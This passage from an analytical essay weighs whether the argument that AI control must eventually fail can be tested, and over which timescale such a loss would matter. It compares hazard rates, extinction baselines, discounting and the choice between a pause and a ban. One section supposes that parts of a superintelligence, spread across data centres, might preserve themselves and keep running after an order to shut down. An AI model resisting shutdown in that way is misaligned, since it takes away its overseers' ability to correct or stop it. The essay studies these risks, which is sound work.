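Adding a date removes this asymmetry. If control still holds on 1 January 2201, the claim that it must fail by the end of 2200 is false. A claim about probability is harder to refute, but it can still be tested against evidence. Suppose the claim is that every agent of a certain kind has at least an even chance of escaping control within ten years. If 20 such agents all stay under control for ten years, and their chances of escape are independent, then under that claim the probability of this outcome was less than one in a million.

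Critics have raised the same complaint about *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems such as nuclear power plants, where the parts interact in complex ways and a failure in one quickly affects others. He called these accidents normal because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. His critics objected that we can then learn nothing from a plant's perfect record, since its accident may not have happened yet. Samir Shrivastava and colleagues (2009) suggested that Perrow and the researchers who study unusually reliable organisations disagree partly because they look at different spans of time. An organisation may run a dangerous system well for decades and then have an accident.

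*Substrate Needs Convergence* is open to the same complaint, since it places the outcome only "over the long term". In *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a defender tells a critic that short-term behaviour does not matter to the argument, because the concern is the long term. If so, several decades of safe behaviour would not be evidence against the argument.

The defenders reasonably answer that one can test an argument by testing its premises. Ellen says that research on the limits of control is meant to verify both that the premises are empirically sound and that the reasoning is valid. Physicists know that a perpetual motion machine will stop without watching it forever, because they have confirmed the conservation of energy in experiments that last minutes. Insisting on waiting for the predicted event would also be reckless when that event is human extinction.

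Perrow's defenders can give a similar answer. His theory implies that complex, tightly connected systems have more accidents of a certain kind than simple, loosely connected ones. Researchers can test this by comparing the two over a few decades, if they agree beforehand on how to classify the systems and accidents.

For the answer to work, short experiments must be able to contradict the premises. Conservation of energy meets this condition, and it also helps to produce dates, since an engineer who measures a flywheel's energy and friction can calculate when it will stop. The premise that no system can have enough control to preserve its goals would need to be testable too. For example, it might imply that machinery that redesigns more of its own parts each year drifts further from its original goals, even when its monitors get all the computing power they can use. Researchers could test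 that in small factories or software systems within a few years. If drift did not increase with the rate of redesign, they would have reason to doubt the premise long before any predicted date of extinction.

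## Which timescale matters

Even a proof that included a date for the loss of control would not show whether that date is early enough to matter. If control had an even chance of failing by 2500, a company that replaces its models every two years would have little reason to change its plans, but someone who hopes that people will still exist in a million years would have a strong reason to change theirs.

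### The candidate spans

The third column of the table gives the constant yearly hazard that would produce a 50% chance of losing control within the span. The last column gives the chance of losing control within the span if the hazard is one in 10,000 a year.

| Span | Years | Hazard for an even chance of loss | Chance of loss at 1 in 10,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working life of one AI model | 2 | 29% | 0.02% |
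| Dakara's temporary helper | 20 | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Human lifetime | 73 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Landry's estimate | under 500 | 0.14% | 4.9% |
| Typical mammal species | about 1 million | 1 in 1.4 million | almost 100% |
| Earth's remaining habitability | about 1 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion | almost 100% |
| Last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | almost 100% |
| Last black holes evaporate | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁰⁰ | almost 100% |

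The first row is based on GPT-4, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT from March 2023 to April 2025. A self-modifying agent could stay in service much longer, since it would keep updating itself. The human lifetime is the worldwide average life expectancy at birth.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites fossil estimates for mammals that include 0.4 and 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which imply average species lifetimes of 2.5 million and about 560,000 years. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) argues that the usual benchmark of one extinction per million species-years is substantially too high. If so, a typical species lasts longer than the table suggests.

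The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the Earth too hot for people in about a billion years, though models differ by hundreds of millions of years. The last two rows follow *A Dying Universe* (1997), in which the astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin worked out what would happen to stars, planets and black holes over extremely long periods.

Landry's 500-year period starts only when machinery can maintain itself without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, though she also calls it a late milestone. If she is right, Landry's period will begin within the lifetimes of many people alive today and end centuries after they have died.

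Landry does not argue from unlimited time, and Dakara needs control for only 20 years, so neither side's argument depends on whether control lasts until the heat death of the universe. If a system stayed under control for a billion years and then failed, a proof that control must fail before heat death would be correct, but people would have survived about a thousand times as long as a typical mammal species.

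### Dakara's comparison

Dakara's case for treating the comparative claim (e) as decisive has five premises.

1. What matters is whether people fare better with the system than without it.
2. Without the system, humanity would survive for only a limited time.
3. Control therefore has to last only until people would have died out anyway.
4. It may not even have to last that long, because a superintelligence could spend 20 years giving people technology that helps them survive, and then destroy itself.
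5. A superintelligence could keep its values stable for those 20 years.

To illustrate, Dakara compared extinction in 50 years with extinction in 10¹² years. The later date is better, but Dakara was comparing a future with alignment to one without it, and the future without alignment might contain a misaligned superintelligence. Landry wants to compare building a superintelligence with never building one, and people might last much longer than 50 years if they never build one.

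Dakara also argued that the system's failures of foresight matter little. If a bioterrorist got past an aligned superintelligence, the same attack would have been easier against defences designed by people. So Dakara thought the system mainly had to keep its own values from changing. This argument leaves out the accidental harm that a well-meaning system might cause by existing, which was one of Landry's main concerns.

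How much risk the 20-year plan could justify depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose the yearly chance of human extinction is one in 1,000, and the system's technology would reduce it to one in 10,000. Expected survival time would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 years. Someone who wanted to maximise expected years could then accept almost a 90 per cent chance that the system killed everyone at the start. Someone who cared only about humanity surviving the next 50 years could accept at most a 4.4 per cent chance, because the technology would have little time to help.

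### How long people would last without the system

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated part of this baseline, the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural hazard had been one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they consider the true hazard almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the hazard is probably below that too. Over the two million years of the genus *Homo*, a hazard of one in 870,000 a year gives the same one-in-ten chance of survival.

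Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, which could make the risk look too low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. The bias at most doubled their upper bounds, unless developing science early was practically impossible, which they find implausible. Even at an annual risk of one in 14,000, natural causes would have less than a 4 per cent chance of ending humanity within Landry's 500 years.

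We can learn little from the record of survival about the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such human-caused risks are probably larger than natural ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their highest natural rate. The one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year, but an average risk a quarter as high would still exceed their strictest natural bound.

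In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next hundred years. That includes a one in ten chance of a catastrophe from unaligned AI. A baseline for life without a superintelligence has to exclude the AI risk, which leaves about 7 per cent. If the risk stayed at that level every century, the average time until a catastrophe would be about 1,300 years, with roughly a one in three chance of one within 500.

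These figures are judgements, but they help show what the comparative claim requires. If Landry is right that self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction in under 500 years, then on Ord's figures people would survive longer by never building it. If extinction took 5,000 years on average and the machinery removed the other dangers in the meantime, people would survive longer by building it.

The baseline might also change with time. Petillo suggested that people, unlike self-sufficient machines, have a reason to stop before they ruin the natural world, because they depend on it. Dakara doubted that this dependence would be a strong enough safeguard, and suggested that shared values may have done more to keep people from destroying themselves. If so, the baseline could get worse as those values changed.

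### Whether a system could stop after twenty years

Landry objected to premise 4 on the grounds that there might be several superintelligences, and one of them might refuse to destroy itself. Dakara replied that the first one built would prevent the others. Landry called this a fairy tale in which a white knight always arrives in time. Dakara's reply assumes a great deal, because a system able to stop every competitor on Earth would need enormous power from the start. Landry thinks that power is what makes its mistakes so dangerous.

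Landry also doubted that a single system would stop as a whole, because some of its parts might act to preserve themselves. Dakara compared the system to a person who jumps off a cliff, whose arm can't decide to stay behind. But the parts of a system spread over many data centres can run separately. If it had a million copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of ignoring the order to stop, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one kept running.

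Another participant in the discussion said that the stage of deployment matters. A system still confined to a laboratory could probably shut down easily. Once it had spread across the world, a shutdown might leave only the parts that were hardest to switch off. Dakara expected monitors to have replaced such parts long before then. Engineers could test this by ordering sections of a large system to shut down and counting how many components kept running.

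Landry's other reply was that the system would do harm early, merely by existing. He compared it to a nuclear bomb trying to contain its own blast as it explodes in a city. A bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, so the comparison assumes that the harm would come too quickly to control. Landry also said that a superintelligence becomes more dangerous the longer it exists. That would be a reason to prefer one that lasted 20 years to one that lasted 500, which partly supports Dakara's plan.

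A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* had similarly proposed that if an aligned superintelligence could not exist without people dying, it could notice this and shut itself down, after spending much less than 500 years improving the world. It might, for example, document the dangers of building AI and teach people to reason better. Ellen answered that nobody should stake all life on Earth on a system doing this, especially one developed by competing companies. His answer concerns whether anyone will build such a system, but the commenter was arguing only that one is possible.

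Petillo said that if people destroyed themselves first, substrate-needs convergence would become irrelevant, but the argument for it would still be valid. He compared this to global warming, which won't stop the Sun from exploding but may affect how much people care that it will. (The Sun will swell rather than explode, but the analogy holds.) Dakara accepted Petillo's point. Since a valid argument can still be irrelevant, anyone who wants people to act on this one has to show that the loss of control would come before alternatives such as self-destruction.

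### Who should care about a distant loss

With a constant yearly hazard r, the expected remaining time is about 1/r years, or 10,000 years if r is one in 10,000. Someone concerned only with the next 50 years would see a 0.5 per cent chance of loss and might well accept it. But for someone who values every year of human survival equally, up to the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable, the same hazard destroys 99.999 per cent of the future's potential value. To keep half that value, the hazard would have to be below about one in 630 million a year.

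This doesn't mean the second person should oppose the system, because an expected 10,000 years is much better than 1,300, even though it is a tiny part of a billion. Delaying the system might be better still. If 50 more years of research would lower its annual hazard from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the expected remaining time would rise a hundredfold. Waiting those 50 years would carry about a 4 per cent risk of some other catastrophe, on the baseline derived from Ord's figures.

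Ord uses the term "existential security" for a future in which existential risk is low and stays low. Over unlimited time, the risks from each century would also have to add up to a finite total. For example, if the risk were 10 per cent this century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that we should expect such a fall. He also argues that a high level of risk makes it less valuable to reduce the risk, though one might expect the opposite. In the simplest model he considers, each century that people survive has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

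v(1 − r)/r.

Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the value of the future from 4v to 5v if r is 20 per cent, and from 999v to 1,000v if r is 0.1 per cent. The gain is v in both cases, because the dangers of later centuries remain. So if people are likely to die out soon whatever happens, saving them this century gains only a few centuries.

People who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable can avoid this result by assuming that the danger will soon pass. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis, and *High risk, low reward* describes it as a "questionable empirical assumption". One common reason for believing it is that people will settle other planets. *Summary*, Harris's account of Thorstad's paper, includes this among the reasons Thorstad finds unconvincing. Settlements elsewhere would protect people from an asteroid that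 hit the Earth, but a hostile superintelligence could follow them there.

Thorstad's doubts are a problem for Dakara, whose temporary helper is valuable only if its technology keeps the risk low after the helper has gone. They also weaken the case for banning self-sufficient machinery to protect the far future, since other dangers might end that future anyway. However, a permanent ban would reduce the risk in this century and every later one. If it cut the total risk from 20 to 10 per cent a century, the expected value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v.

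Discounting can make even a fairly early loss seem unimportant. Economists often reduce the weight of later benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 per cent a year, the deaths of eight billion people in 500 years would count as much as about 3,000 deaths today. At 1 per cent, they would count as much as about 55 million. Even if Landry's figure were exactly right, the disaster would weigh over two million times more with no discount than at 3 per cent.

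Many philosophers reject discounting people's lives merely because they come later. It is less controversial to give future benefits less weight because people might not survive to enjoy them. A risk of 20 per cent a century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.2 per cent a year. Thorstad therefore suggests that if the risk is high, there is less need for the controversial kind of discounting.

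### The burden of proof

Ellen thinks that if other researchers verify the argument for substrate-needs convergence, that should be enough to shift resources from research on controlling AI to stopping its development. *The Control Problem* objects to learning by trial and error because extinction would leave no one to try again. It also points out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy spent tens of millions of dollars on technical research based on the assumption that a solution existed. Before accepting such a large change, critics want an estimate of how soon control would fail.

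Dakara tested Ellen and Landry's position with an imaginary cancer vaccine made of an unfamiliar material. Doctors had tried it for 150 years and found no side effects in the people who took it, their children or their grandchildren. Dakara asked whether Landry would throw it away. Landry answered that such a record might be enough for a process whose effects grow steadily, but not for one whose effects grow exponentially. He added that the manufacturer would have little reason to look for late effects.

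The strength of the record as evidence depends on how fast the harm grows. A harm that doubled every ten years would become about 33,000 times larger in 150 years, so doctors would probably notice it. One that doubled every century would become less than three times larger in that time, and they could easily miss it. A long clean record is therefore better evidence against a disaster in the next few decades than against one in the next few centuries, but no self-sufficient AI system has any record.

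If Ellen's demand is mistaken, people lose whatever benefits the system would have brought. A superintelligence might prevent many of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and it might also protect people from other catastrophes. On Ord's figures, catastrophes not caused by AI carry a risk of about 0.8 per cent over ten years, so a ten-year pause would forgo at most that much protection while it lasted. The pause would improve humanity's chances of survival if it lowered the risk of losing control by more than 0.8 percentage points.

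If the critics are wrong and developers keep building while everyone waits for a rate, humans could go extinct. The wait might be very long, because the rate at which failures become permanent is so hard to measure. But the critics could ask for a rate and still support a pause until someone supplies it. As long as the pause lasted, their demand would have no worse consequences than Ellen's.

The missing date matters more for a permanent ban than for a temporary pause. If control can never last, a ten-year pause only postpones the loss, unless people use the time to find a design the argument doesn't cover or decide never to build the system. Whether they should give up the system for good depends on how long control would last. If people would survive 1,300 years on average without the system and 300 with it, a permanent ban would give them an extra thousand years. If they would survive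 5,000 years with it, the ban would shorten their survival by 3,700 years.
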